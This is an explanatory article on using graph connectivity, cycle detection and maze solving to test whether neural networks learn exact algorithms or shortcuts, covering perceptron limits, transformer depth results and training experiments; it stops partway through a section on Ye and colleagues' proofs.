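# Connectivity, Cycle Detection and Maze Solving as Tests of Whether Neural Networks Learn Algorithms

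## What are these tasks, and why are they used to test for learned algorithms?

Connectivity, cycle detection and maze solving are elementary problems about points and the links between them. Connectivity means deciding whether a path of links joins two points. Cycle detection means deciding whether any of the links form a closed loop. Maze solving is connectivity on a grid of cells, which means deciding whether an open route leads from the entrance to the exit. Computer scientists have had exact methods for all three for decades. These methods fit on a page and give the right answer on an input of any size.

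Machine learning researchers use the same problems to examine neural networks. They train a network on examples with known answers, usually small or typical ones, and then test it on examples that are larger or differently shaped. The network would keep answering correctly if it had learned one of the exact methods, but would start to fail if it had learned a rule of thumb that merely fit the training examples. The idea goes back at least to 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert used connectivity to show the limits of the perceptron, an early form of neural network. *Chain-of-Sketch* (Lotfi, Fini and colleagues, 2024) modeled several of its tests on that study.

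### Graphs, components and cycles

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, and a set of pairs of nodes, called edges. Erickson (2017) warns in the lecture notes *Basic Graph Algorithms* against confusing a graph with a drawing of it, since the same graph can be drawn in many ways. The degree of a node is the number of edges attached to it. A path leads from one node to another along edges without visiting any node twice, and a cycle is the same except that it ends where it started. A connected component is a group of nodes that can all reach one another but no other nodes. When edges have a direction, like one-way streets, connectivity is called reachability, and A may reach B even if B cannot reach A.

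The distance between two nodes is the number of edges on the shortest path between them. The diameter of a graph is the largest distance between any two nodes in the same component. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) define diameter this way in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* because it stays finite when a graph is disconnected. Under the more common definition, a disconnected graph has infinite diameter.

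The running example uses two graphs, each with six nodes numbered 1 to 6. The first is a hexagon with edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 5–6 and 6–1. The second is a pair of triangles, with edges 1–2, 2–3 and 3–1 in one triangle and 4–5, 5–6 and 6–4 in the other.

| | Hexagon | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 6 | 6 |
| Edges | 6 | 6 |
| Degree of every node | 2 | 2 |
| Connected components | 1 | 2 |
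| Cycles | 1 | 2 |
| Diameter | 3 | 1 |

The two graphs have the same number of nodes and the same degrees, and in both, edges join 6 of the 15 possible pairs of nodes. Telling them apart requires following the edges. Lotfi and colleagues extend this contrast to any size in their "cycles task", which presents 2n nodes that form either one ring of 2n or two rings of n. The hexagon and the triangles are the case n = 3. Knowing the links among any n − 1 of the nodes does not help determine which case it is, so raising n makes the task harder.

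### A maze is a graph

A maze can be turned into a graph by making each cell a node and joining neighbouring cells with an edge wherever no wall separates them. For example, suppose a grid has two rows and three columns, with cells numbered 1, 2, 3 from left to right in the top row and 6, 5, 4 in the bottom row. If the only wall inside the grid is between the two middle cells, 2 and 5, the graph is the hexagon, and the maze is a single loop. Adding a wall between cells 6 and 1 breaks the loop and leaves one path between any two cells.

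*Undirected Graphs*, a chapter of an online Princeton textbook, calls this kind of loop-free maze "perfect" and describes how to generate one. The algorithm starts at one cell with every wall in place. It repeatedly moves to a random unvisited neighbouring cell, removing the wall between the two, and goes back to the previous cell when there is no unvisited neighbour. It stops once it has visited every cell. The result is a tree, which is a connected graph without cycles. Researchers who want loops then remove more walls at random, and the probability of removing each one is called the maze's percolation.

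A picture of a maze is also a graph, on a finer scale, with each pixel as a node. Erickson illustrates this with the paint-bucket tool in drawing programs, which recolours a whole region from one click. Edges join neighbouring pixels of the same colour, so an image of n by n pixels gives a graph of n² nodes and at most 2n² edges. Filling the region is the same problem as finding every node reachable from the clicked pixel.

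### The exact methods, step by step

Breadth-first search explores a graph outward from a start node, one step of distance at a time. The program keeps a queue of nodes that it has marked as reached but whose neighbours it has not yet checked. It takes the next node from the queue, marks that node's unmarked neighbours, adds them to the back, and repeats until the queue is empty. On the hexagon, starting from node 1, it marks 2 and 6 at distance 1, then 3 and 5 at distance 2, then 4 at distance 3, and the search ends with all six nodes marked. On the triangles, it marks 2 and 3, and the search ends with 4, 5 and 6 unmarked, so no path leads from 1 to 4. To count components, the program starts a new search from any unmarked node, repeats this until every node is marked, and counts the searches.

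Erickson's short proof that such a search never errs applies to graphs of any size or shape. Suppose the search marks every node up to some distance from the start. A node one step further out has a neighbour at that distance, so the search will find the node when it reaches that neighbour. The search also moves only along edges, so it never marks a node that can't be reached from the start. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus the number of edges. In a maze, the search spreads outward from the entrance until it reaches the exit or has nowhere left to go. A loop-free maze can also be solved by dead-end filling, which closes off one dead end after another until only the path is left. Some trained networks appear to work this way.

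Matrix powering gets the same answer by arithmetic. It starts with the adjacency table, which has a row and a column for every node and a 1 wherever an edge joins the two. Ye and colleagues also put a 1 on the diagonal, as though each node had an edge to itself. In the k-th power of this table, the entry in row i and column j is the number of k-step walks from i to j, where a walk may revisit nodes or stay put. The row for node 1 changes as follows as k increases:

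| Power of the table | Hexagon, row for node 1 | Two triangles, row for node 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 3 2 1 0 1 2 | 3 3 3 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 7 6 3 2 3 6 | 9 9 9 0 0 0 |

The fourth entry in the hexagon's last row is 2 because there are two ways around the ring from node 1 to node 4. In the triangles, the zeros remain at every power because no walk crosses from one component to the other. With n nodes, no shortest path has more than n − 1 steps, so two nodes are in the same component exactly when their entry in the n-th power is above zero. Squaring the table repeatedly gives the powers 2, 4, 8 and so on, so each multiplication doubles the path length covered, whereas each round of breadth-first search extends it by one step.

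Depth-first search, the usual method for finding cycles, follows one route as far as it can before it backs up. On the hexagon it runs from node 1 through 2, 3, 4 and 5 to 6, where it finds an edge back to 1. An edge to a visited node closes a cycle, unless the search has just come from that node. Without this exception, every edge would count as a cycle. On the triangles the search finds a cycle at node 3, starts again at 4, and finds another at 6. In an answer in *GraphOmni* (2025), a benchmark that presents graphs to large language models as text, Qwen-2.5 ignored the exception, treating the entries (6, 5) and (5, 6) as a cycle although they are one edge written in both directions.

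### Counting edges instead of finding cycles

An identity connects the quantities so far, for any graph whose edges have no direction:

edges = nodes − components + independent cycles

The number of independent cycles is the smallest number of edges whose removal leaves no cycle. The identity holds because we can build any graph one edge at a time, starting from bare nodes that are each a separate component. A new edge either joins two components, which lowers their number by one, or joins two nodes already connected by a path, which creates one new independent cycle. Either way, both sides of the equation rise by one. The hexagon gives 6 = 6 − 1 + 1 and the triangles give 6 = 6 − 2 + 2. In a perfect maze, each extra wall opened adds exactly one independent cycle.

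Since a graph has at least one component, an undirected graph with at least as many edges as nodes must contain a cycle. So a program can often detect a cycle by counting nodes and edges and comparing the totals, without tracing any paths. This rule never gives a false positive, but it can't determine whether a graph with fewer edges than nodes has a cycle. A path through six nodes has five edges and no cycle, while a triangle plus three isolated nodes has only three edges but contains a cycle. A network that had learned that more edges make a cycle more likely would wrongly judge the path more likely to have one. The rule also fails for directed graphs. Three edges from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 3 join three nodes without forming a directed cycle.

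How well a network can detect cycles by counting edges depends on the data. In a random graph with n nodes, where each possible edge is present independently with probability p, the average number of edges is p × n(n − 1)/2. This exceeds n when p is above 2/(n − 1), which is about 0.105 for 20 nodes. At p = 0.3, a 20-node graph has 57 edges on average and practically every graph contains a cycle, so a network could score almost perfectly by always answering "yes".

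### Shortcuts, and tests that expose them

Edge counting is an example of a shortcut. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions. It gives the example of a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures of the same sort well, but did no better than guessing when the shapes changed places, because it had learned their location. The training pictures could be classified by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the data favoured shape, the intended rule.

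Animals do this too. In one of the best-known cases, rats in an Oxford laboratory seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in the colour of the walls, even though rats have poor colour vision. According to The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, a popular account by some of the same researchers, the rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the ability disappeared.

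In-distribution test cases are generated in the same way as the training data, while out-of-distribution cases are generated differently. Geirhos and colleagues stress that in-distribution tests cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended solution, because the misleading correlation is present in both the training and test data. An out-of-distribution test can distinguish them if it breaks the correlation. Most of the work on graphs and mazes relies on an out-of-distribution test of size generalisation, which means staying accurate on inputs larger than any in training.

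Shortcuts of this kind are hard to keep out of reasoning problems. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (2022) argues that the number of rules in a logic puzzle gives some information about its answer in any dataset that hasn't been deliberately balanced. A model trained on ordinary puzzles did worse on balanced ones. Graphs have a similar problem, because adding an edge can connect two nodes but can never disconnect them. Graphs with more edges are therefore connected more often in almost any dataset that isn't designed to prevent it.

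### Why graphs and mazes suit the purpose

The correct answers to these tasks are certain. For connectivity, the intended solution is a few lines of code that correctly label every example, including kinds of input that nobody has yet tried on the network. By contrast, Geirhos and colleagues point out that nobody can write down the intended solution for a task like recognising cows in photographs, which is why people use machine learning for it.

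Data are also unlimited, because a generator can produce random graphs or mazes and the exact method can label them. The inputs must be large enough to prevent memorisation. Six numbered nodes have 15 possible pairs, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible graphs, few enough for a network to memorise. With 20 nodes there are 2¹⁹⁰, or about 10⁵⁷, and a training set can include only a tiny fraction of them.

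The experimenter can also change one kind of difficulty while holding the others fixed. Ye and colleagues test on two separate chains of ten nodes and on two separate cliques of ten, where a clique is a group of nodes with an edge between every pair. Both graphs have 20 nodes and two components. The chains have a diameter of 9, 18 edges and no cycles, while the cliques have a diameter of 1, 90 edges and 72 independent cycles. A network that handles the cliques but fails on the chains has trouble with distance, since both graphs have the same number of nodes. The experimenter can also vary the layout. The hexagon remains the same graph if its nodes are renumbered or it is drawn with crossing lines, so these changes do not affect an exact method and should not affect a network's accuracy.

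Connectivity appeals to Ye and colleagues largely because researchers know a plausible shortcut in advance. On typical random graphs, two nodes with many edges each are probably connected, so a rule that looks only at degrees will mostly be right. The rule fails on a graph made of two equal, disconnected cliques, where every node has many neighbours but cannot reach half of the nodes. Researchers can therefore build test cases on which the shortcut and the algorithm must give different answers. However, *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* argues that identifying every statistical feature a model could use as a shortcut is infeasible, because these features can combine into new ones without limit.

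These tasks can also be scored strictly, by exact-match accuracy, which is the share of inputs on which every part of the output is right. A correct algorithm would score 100%. A graph of 20 nodes has 190 pairs, so a network that judged 99% of pairs correctly, with its errors scattered at random, would get the whole graph right only about 15% of the time.

### How a neural network takes in a graph or a maze

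A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, has layers that let every piece of its input draw information from every other piece. If the pieces are words, the graph is written as text, for instance as a list of edges. The hexagon can be written as 46,080 different lists, because its six edges can be put in 720 orders and each edge can be written in two ways. Ye and colleagues use the adjacency table and give the transformer one row per node. The extra 1 on the diagonal also identifies the row's node. Lotfi and colleagues draw their graphs and mazes as images and cut the images into square patches, so the network has to recognise the lines as well as follow them.

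Recurrent networks apply the same block of computation repeatedly, usually to an image or grid of the maze. The experimenter can run them for more steps when a maze is larger than those in training, much as breadth-first search runs longer on a larger maze.

A graph neural network uses the graph's edges as its own connections, so it doesn't have to work out the graph's structure from input data. Each node holds a state and repeatedly updates it from its neighbours' states. This closely resembles the exact methods, but it can fail to distinguish the two graphs in the running example. If every node starts with state 1 and adds its neighbours' states to its own at each step, the states become 3, then 9, then 27 at every node in both the hexagon and the triangles. *A Survey on The Expressive Power of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) states that such networks cannot tell apart any two graphs of the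 same size in which all nodes have the same degree and start with the same state. *Distance-Restricted Folklore Weisfeiler-Leman GNNs with Provable Cycle Counting Power* (2023) states that they also cannot count a graph's cycles, whatever their length. Marking one node is enough to distinguish the graphs in this example. If node 1 starts with 1 and the others with 0, the states follow the rows of the matrix-powering table above, and node 4 becomes positive in the hexagon but stays at zero in the triangles.

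### Representing, finding and using an algorithm

The statement "this network can do connectivity" can mean at least three things, and people who discuss the results often run them together.

The claim that a neural network can solve one of these tasks may be about representation or training. A claim about representation is that some setting of the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, makes it compute the right answers. One can prove this by writing down such weights, without training the network. A claim about training is that the usual procedure, which starts from random weights and corrects them example by example, finds such a setting. Whether it does depends on the data and can vary between runs. Ye and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist for a simplified transformer, but find that ordinary training on random graphs tends to end in the degree shortcut.

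The claim may instead be about use, meaning that a particular trained network uses the algorithm to get its answers on the inputs at hand. Accuracy alone can't establish this, because a network that had memorised all 32,768 graphs on six nodes would pass every six-node test without searching. A network can also fail while using the right algorithm. For example, a three-layer network might spread a mark along one edge per layer, as breadth-first search does. It would correctly find that node 1 of the hexagon reaches node 4, three steps away. On a ring of eight nodes, it would wrongly report no connection between opposite nodes, because they are four steps apart and it has only three layers.

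## How much computation do these tasks need, and which networks can do it?

Breadth-first search and matrix powering take as many steps as the graph requires. Most neural networks have a fixed number of layers, each doing a limited amount of work, so some networks cannot compute connectivity whatever their weights. The first well-known proof of such a limit was for the perceptron.

### A weighted vote cannot decide connectedness

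In *Perceptrons* (1969), Minsky and Papert define a perceptron as a device that takes a weighted vote of many small detectors, each of which reads part of a picture and outputs 1 or 0. The device multiplies each output by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. The detectors need some restriction, because one that read the whole picture could compute the answer by itself. One natural restriction is that each detector reads only points within a fixed distance of one another.

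Four figures show why such a device fails. Each has three long horizontal lines, one above another, and at each end a short upright stroke joins the middle line to either the top line or the bottom line. Two of the figures are connected and two are not. The lines are so long that no detector reaches both ends. The detectors near the left end contribute L₁ to the total if the left stroke goes up and L₂ if it goes down, and those near the right end likewise contribute R₁ or R₂. All the others contribute a fixed amount M, because the four figures are identical away from the ends.

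| Left stroke | Right stroke | Resulting figure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| up | down | one S-shaped curve (connected) | L₁ + R₂ + M |
| down | up | one Z-shaped curve (connected) | L₂ + R₁ + M |
| up | up | a closed loop and a separate line | L₁ + R₁ + M |
| down | down | a closed loop and a separate line | L₂ + R₂ + M |

If the perceptron classified all four figures correctly, the totals for the two connected figures would each exceed the threshold, so their sum would be more than twice the threshold. The totals for the two disconnected figures would not exceed it, so their sum would be at most twice the threshold. But both sums equal L₁ + L₂ + R₁ + R₂ + 2M, so no choice of weights works, even with more detectors of the same kind. Minsky and Papert point out that the proof does not involve learning.

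Two years earlier, Minsky and Papert (1967), in *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, had restricted the detectors differently. A detector could read points anywhere in the picture, but only a limited number of them. They called the smallest number that was enough to recognize a property the "order" of that property. Some properties of whole figures, such as convexity, have a low order. Detectors that read three points each are enough for convexity, because a figure is convex unless it contains two points whose midpoint lies outside it. Connectedness has no finite order, so the number of points a detector must read keeps growing with the size of the picture.

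Minsky and Papert's proof uses a striped picture, for example one with 21 rows of 400 squares, in which every odd row is entirely black and each even row contains some pattern of black squares. The figure is connected exactly when every even row has at least one black square, which joins the rows above and below it. Minsky and Papert show that at least one detector must read 10 or more squares to decide this, and that more rows require larger detectors. In a note added in proof, they report that the required detector size, called the order, grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of squares in the picture. Lotfi and colleagues define a similar measure for networks that learn from examples, the "globality degree", which is the smallest number of input pieces that together give usable information about the answer.

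### What local detectors can count

Local detectors can, however, count the number of components minus the number of holes. Minsky and Papert take this from Euler's relation between the vertices, edges and faces of a figure. For a drawing with lines one square thick, it amounts to the edge-counting identity for graphs, which gives

components − holes = black squares − adjacent pairs of black squares

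Each detector needs to read only one square or one neighbouring pair. But the count, components minus holes, does not separate the connected line figures from the disconnected ones. The connected ones have one component and no hole, and the disconnected ones have two components and one hole, so the count is 1 for all four. It is 0 for both the hexagon and the two triangles. Neither the number of components nor the number of holes has a finite order on its own.

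The identity also implies that a perceptron can determine whether a figure is connected if the figure is guaranteed to have no holes. This result surprised Minsky and Papert, according to Doroudi's *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*. It matters for the design of maze tests because a loop-free grid is in one piece exactly when its cells outnumber its openings by one. A network could therefore compare these counts to decide whether every cell is reachable, without tracing any route. This shortcut doesn't work when the question is whether two particular cells are connected in a grid that may be in several pieces.

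A step-by-step machine does much better than a vote and needs very little memory. The 1967 paper gives a program that scans the picture square by square and stores only two positions. Whenever the scan enters a new stretch of the figure, the program walks around the boundary there. If the walk meets a square that comes earlier in the scan, the stretch belongs to a component already found. If the walk returns to its start without meeting one, the stretch begins a new component, so the figure is disconnected. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 squares, the two positions take about 40 bits.

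Minsky and Papert concluded that connectedness is inherently serial. They also doubted that a second layer would help much, and conjectured that a two-layer machine would need nearly as many units as there are closed curves in the picture. Networks now have dozens of layers, and theorists mostly study how the number of layers must grow with the size of the graph.

### Message passing reaches one step per round

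In a graph neural network, a node receives messages only from its neighbours, so after k rounds its state depends only on nodes within k steps. In both a single ring of 100 nodes and a pair of separate rings of 50, the nodes within 24 steps of any node form a chain. After 24 rounds, therefore, no node's state is enough to determine which of the two graphs it belongs to, even if every node has a unique number.

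Without such numbers, extra rounds do not help either, as the hexagon and the two triangles showed. Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms*, relate this limit to the Weisfeiler-Leman test, an older procedure for comparing graphs that repeatedly relabels each node according to its neighbours' labels. They conclude that message-passing networks without node identifiers cannot solve connectivity at all. Standard designs avoid this by giving the nodes identifying features.

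Message-passing networks still need more rounds to carry information over longer distances. Drawing on earlier work by Andreas Loukas, Sanford and colleagues show that if messages have a fixed size, the number of rounds needed for the worst graphs of n nodes grows at least roughly with the square root of n for a form of connectivity, and roughly with n for cycle detection. A network can use fewer rounds only if it sends larger messages. A transformer has no such restriction, because any token can draw information from any other in a single layer.

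### Why fixed depth falls short and a logarithm is enough

Transformers have a different limit. Theorists have shown that, under mild assumptions about the precision of its arithmetic, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that can be solved by circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of levels and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input size. Each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold, as a perceptron does.

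Connectivity probably lies outside TC⁰. It is "complete" for the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows with the logarithm of the input size, so if TC⁰ contained connectivity, it would contain all of those problems too. Most complexity theorists think it does not, but they have not proved this. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that a transformer of fixed depth stays in TC⁰ even when its width grows as a power of the input size, so extra width probably would not let it solve connectivity.

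They also prove that a little extra depth is enough. Their transformer repeats one block of layers about log₂ n times for a graph of n nodes, which is the number of times one must double 1 to reach n. It repeatedly squares the adjacency table, using yes-or-no entries instead of counts, and each squaring doubles the path length covered. In each round, the network marks the pair (i, j) if the current table marks both (i, k) and (k, j) for some midpoint k. On the hexagon, the starting table links node 1 to nodes 2 and 6. The first round adds nodes 3 and 5, and the second adds node 4 by way of node 3.

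Each round takes two layers. The input includes a blank token for every triple (i, k, j), which serves as working space. In the first layer, each blank token looks up the entries for (i, k) and (k, j) and records whether both are marked. In the second, each pair (i, j) checks all the blank tokens that share its endpoints. The network also needs 17 layers of preparation and one to read off the answer, for a total of 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n nodes, where the brackets mean rounding up. A network of 32 layers, a common depth for small language models, can handle 128 nodes, and one of 80 layers can handle 2.1 billion.

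The second figure is of little use for judging real models, because the construction needs n³ blank tokens, which is about 2.1 million for 128 nodes and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion nodes. The layer count bounds only depth, and the construction uses far more space than breadth-first search.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves a similar result with less space. It shows that a transformer, using about one layer per round, can simulate a large group of computers that each have a small memory and exchange messages in rounds, as in the systems that process web-scale data. Since such a group can find connected components in few rounds, a transformer can find them in few layers. The depth it needs grows with the logarithm of the largest component diameter, and its width grows only with a small power of the input size. For the simplified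 transformer of Ye and colleagues, the corresponding limit is a diameter of exactly 3ᴸ for L layers. The saving in space depends on the strong assumption that the part of each layer that processes a single token can compute any function.

### One cycle or two

The group of computers can also simulate a transformer, in a number of rounds proportional to its layers. A well-known conjecture is that the computers need a number of rounds proportional to log n to tell a single ring of n nodes from two rings of n/2. The hexagon and the two triangles are the smallest case. If the conjecture is true, no transformer whose width is small compared with the diameter can decide connectivity with fewer layers than some multiple of the logarithm, because simulating it would give the computers a faster method.

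Coy and Czumaj (2021), whose *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* gives the fast method above, call the conjecture widely believed. But Nanongkai and Scquizzato (2020), in *Equivalence Classes and Conditional Hardness in Massively Parallel Computations*, write that it is not clear whether it is true. They also show that counting components, checking whether a graph can be drawn without edges crossing, and several similar problems are equivalent to telling the rings apart, so a method that solved any one of them in a constant number of rounds would lead to constant-round methods for all of them.

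The conjecture also assumes that no computer can store the entire graph, since one that could would be able to tell the rings apart by itself. A transformer as wide as its input could similarly gather everything into one token. *New lower bounds for Massively Parallel Computation from query complexity* (Charikar, Ma and Tan, 2020) points out that the conjecture fails in a stronger, "adaptive" model, where a computer can look up several pieces of shared data within a round, choosing each one based on what it has just read. A transformer layer makes all its lookups at once, so it is closer to the conjecture's weaker model.

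### Directed graphs

Reachability in a directed graph is probably harder than connectivity in an undirected one. Omer Reingold proved that a computer can solve the undirected problem while storing little more than a few node numbers. For directed graphs, the only known method that uses so little memory requires a machine that guesses. The machine starts at one node, guesses which edge to follow at each step, and remembers only its current position and the number of steps taken. The answer is "yes" if some sequence of guesses reaches the target.

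Every problem that such a guessing machine can solve translates into a question about directed reachability. If an ordinary computer could solve directed reachability with the same small memory, it could therefore solve all of these problems too, but theorists doubt that this is possible. One intuition for the doubt is that a walk along directed edges may enter a region that it can never leave, whereas a walk along undirected edges can always turn back.

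Merrill and Sabharwal's construction works on both directed and undirected graphs, because the table used in repeated squaring can mark (i, j) without marking (j, i). Directed graphs are harder when space is limited. The narrow transformers of Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, for example, find components only in undirected graphs.

### Task classes and an experiment

Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues sort graph problems into classes by which transformers can solve them. In the table, N is the number of nodes plus edges.

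| Class | Examples | Depth that suffices | Width that suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | counting nodes or edges, finding a node's degree | one layer | proportional to log N |
| Parallelizable | connectivity, cycle detection, counting components | proportional to log N | a small power of N; cycle detection also needs blank tokens or more width |
| Search | shortest path, diameter, directed reachability | proportional to log N | slightly more than √N |

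They did not know whether narrow transformers with blank tokens could solve the search problems in logarithmic depth. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction appears to show that such transformers can do so for directed reachability, since its width does not grow with the size of the graph.

A single attention layer cannot solve connectivity, cycle detection or shortest paths unless its width times its number of attention heads grows almost in proportion to N. The proof resembles Minsky and Papert's argument about the line figures. Sanford and colleagues build graphs with many possible routes from a start node to an end node, and split each route's variable edges into a near half and a far half. The two nodes are connected if both halves of some route are present. The layer combines a summary of the near edges with a summary of the far edges, and these summaries must hold about as many bits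 as there are routes for the layer to find a matching pair of halves.

Counting edges takes one layer, so a transformer that uses this shortcut can be far simpler than one that searches for cycles.

Sanford and colleagues also trained networks on GraphQA, a set of questions about random graphs with 5 to 20 nodes. They compared three graph neural networks with a 12-layer transformer of about 60 million parameters, trained from scratch, and an 11-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on the task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by number of training examples for the strongest graph network and the two transformers.

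| Task | Graph network, 1,000 | Graph network, 100,000 | Small transformer, 1,000 | Small transformer, 100,000 | Large transformer, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 94.0 | 94.4 | 92.9 | 98.0 | 98.4 |
| Shortest path | 66.8 | 72.6 | 57.4 | 97.1 | 92.8 |
| Cycle detection | 99.0 | 100.0 | 97.1 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Node degree | 99.4 | 99.8 | 31.6 | 91.7 | 68.8 |

With little data, the graph network did well on tasks that depend on a node's immediate surroundings, such as finding its degree. The small transformer overtook it on connectivity and shortest paths when given more examples. This agrees with the theory that message passing works poorly over long distances. Language models given only a prompt did worse, scoring 45.2% to 84.9% on connectivity depending on the prompt style.

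The graphs are a weak test of whether any of these networks follows paths. The training graphs average about 12 nodes and 37 edges, so distances are short and nearly all the graphs contain cycles. In a sample of 1,000, Sanford and colleagues found that the shortest cycle had more than three edges in only 3.2%, so a network could detect cycles by looking for triangles. The weakest graph network scored 83.8% on connectivity and 83.2% on cycle detection with either amount of data, so it probably gave the same answer every time. If so, a score of 94% on connectivity is only about ten points better than ignoring the graph. The test graphs also came from the same distribution as the training graphs, so the test cannot rule out a shortcut.

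### Writing out intermediate steps

A language model can also gain computing power by writing out intermediate steps. It runs all its layers again for each new token, with everything it has written so far as additional input, so the limit on fixed depth applies to each token separately. On the hexagon, a model could write the order of a breadth-first search as 1, 2, 6, 3, 5, 4, and for each new entry it would only need to look up an unlisted neighbour of a listed node. Earlier theoretical work has shown that a transformer can carry out any algorithm this way if it writes a number of steps that grows with the algorithm's running time.

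Writing only a few intermediate steps does not give a fixed-depth transformer enough computation for connectivity. Merrill and Sabharwal show that with a logarithmic number of steps it stays within TC⁰, even though a logarithmic number of layers is enough to solve connectivity. Blank tokens cannot replace written steps, because they add working space but no sequential steps.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky measure the difference on a task of following a chain of references. The network receives a string of letters, finds the previous occurrence of the last letter, and moves to the letter that follows it. It does this k times and reports where it ends up. A transformer can do this with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers (the brackets mean rounding down), so 16 hops take 6 layers. A one-layer transformer needs at least 16 written steps for 16 hops, unless it is extremely wide. Networks that read a string from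 left to right, such as recurrent networks and the newer Mamba, need either k layers or a very large width. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky leave open how much written steps add to networks with more than one layer.

### Whether training finds these solutions

These results concern what networks can represent, and Sanford, Fatemi and colleagues note that "expressivity does not imply learnability". The negative results also apply to trained networks, because no training procedure can find weights that do not exist. The positive results rely on weights that the theorists chose by hand, so they do not show that training would find such weights.

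Training sometimes finds a similar solution. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky trained transformers of two to six layers on the reference-following task, with strings of 100 letters. The four-layer network succeeded up to 4 hops, the five-layer network up to 8 and the six-layer network up to 16, as the formula predicts. The networks' attention patterns also corresponded to the intermediate results of the hand-built solution.

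Merrill and Sabharwal ran a comparable test in which the network must track a running product of permutations of five objects. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences and recorded the longest length at which the best network of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their theory. They did not train networks on connectivity, the subject of their other main theorem.

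For connectivity itself the evidence is less encouraging, since the simplified transformer of Ye and colleagues usually ended up with the degree shortcut.

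## Why does a transformer trained on random graphs count edges instead of following paths?

Ye and colleagues (ICML 2026) trained ordinary two-layer transformers to predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes in a graph. The training graphs had 20 nodes, and each possible edge was present with probability 0.08. Each network trained on a billion of these graphs, with no repeats.

The networks got almost every new graph from the same generator entirely right. Ye and colleagues then tested them on the two chains and the two cliques of ten nodes described earlier, and exact-match accuracy fell to nearly zero on both. Neither an extensive search over training settings nor adding layers helped.

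A lack of expressive power does not explain the edge counting. With two layers, Ye and colleagues' simplified transformer can handle any diameter up to 9, and both test graphs are within that limit. Ordinary two-layer transformers also later passed the two-chain test after only the training data was changed.

The training graphs favour a shortcut, which is to judge whether two nodes are connected from their degrees. A typical graph has about 15 edges, too few to connect its 20 nodes, and on average four nodes have no edges. Most of the nodes with several edges belong to one large component that holds around half of the graph.

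### A transformer whose steps are easy to trace

To explain the result, Ye and colleagues analyse a "disentangled" transformer. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its output to the numbers already stored for each node, which mixes the results of different layers. The disentangled version appends the output as new columns, so earlier results stay intact. It also leaves out the part of each layer that processes nodes one at a time and keeps only attention, which moves information between nodes. Nichani and colleagues had shown that any attention-only transformer can be rewritten in this form.

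For a graph of n nodes, the network starts with a table h that has one row per node and 2n columns. The first n columns are the identity table, in which each node's row has a 1 in its own column and zeros elsewhere. The other n columns are the adjacency table A, with the extra 1s on the diagonal. Each layer then computes

new columns = (1/n) × ReLU(h W hᵀ) h

Here W is a table of trained weights, and hᵀ is h with rows and columns swapped. The product h W hᵀ gives a score for every pair of nodes, and ReLU replaces negative scores with zero. Multiplying by h then gives each node a sum of all the rows of h, weighted by the scores. The layer attaches these sums to the right of h, which doubles its width. With 20 nodes, h grows from 40 columns to 80 after one layer and 160 after two.

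At the end, the network adds up the blocks of n columns to get one n-by-n table. A positive entry in row i and column j means the network predicts a path between i and j.

### Why each layer triples the distance

If W is the identity matrix, the score of two nodes is the overlap between their rows. For the adjacency half, this overlap is the number of columns where both rows have a 1. The table below shows these scores for node 1 of the hexagon.

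| Node | Columns with a 1 | Shared with node 1 | Has a 1 in column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 6 | 3 | no |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2 | no |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 0 | yes |
| 5 | 4, 5, 6 | 1 | yes |
| 6 | 1, 5, 6 | 2 | no |

Node 1 shares no column with node 4, but it shares column 2 with node 3 and column 6 with node 5. The layer therefore adds the rows of nodes 3 and 5 to node 1's new row, and both have a 1 in column 4. The new entry for nodes 1 and 4 is 2 (before dividing by n), the same as in the third power of the adjacency table. So a single layer connects two nodes that are three steps apart. In the two triangles, node 1 shares no column with nodes 4, 5 or 6, so its entries for them stay at zero.

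The distance triples because attention multiplies three copies of the table. The first step goes from node 1 to the shared column, the second from that column to node 3, and the third from node 3 to node 4. Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling construction multiplies only two copies per round.

The second layer starts from rows that already cover three steps. In a chain of ten nodes numbered in order, node 1's row covers nodes 1 to 4 and node 7's row covers nodes 4 to 10. Because these rows overlap at node 4, node 1 receives node 7's row, which includes node 10, nine steps away. A third layer would extend the reach to 27 steps, and L layers reach 3ᴸ steps. With identity weights, the network is correct on every graph with a diameter of at most 3ᴸ. The two-chain test is exactly at this limit for two layers.

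### Why L layers reach no further

Ye and colleagues also prove that no choice of non-negative weights does better, because for any such weights the network makes a mistake on some graph of diameter 3ᴸ + 1. They prove this by considering whether the network ever gives a positive score to two nodes in different components.
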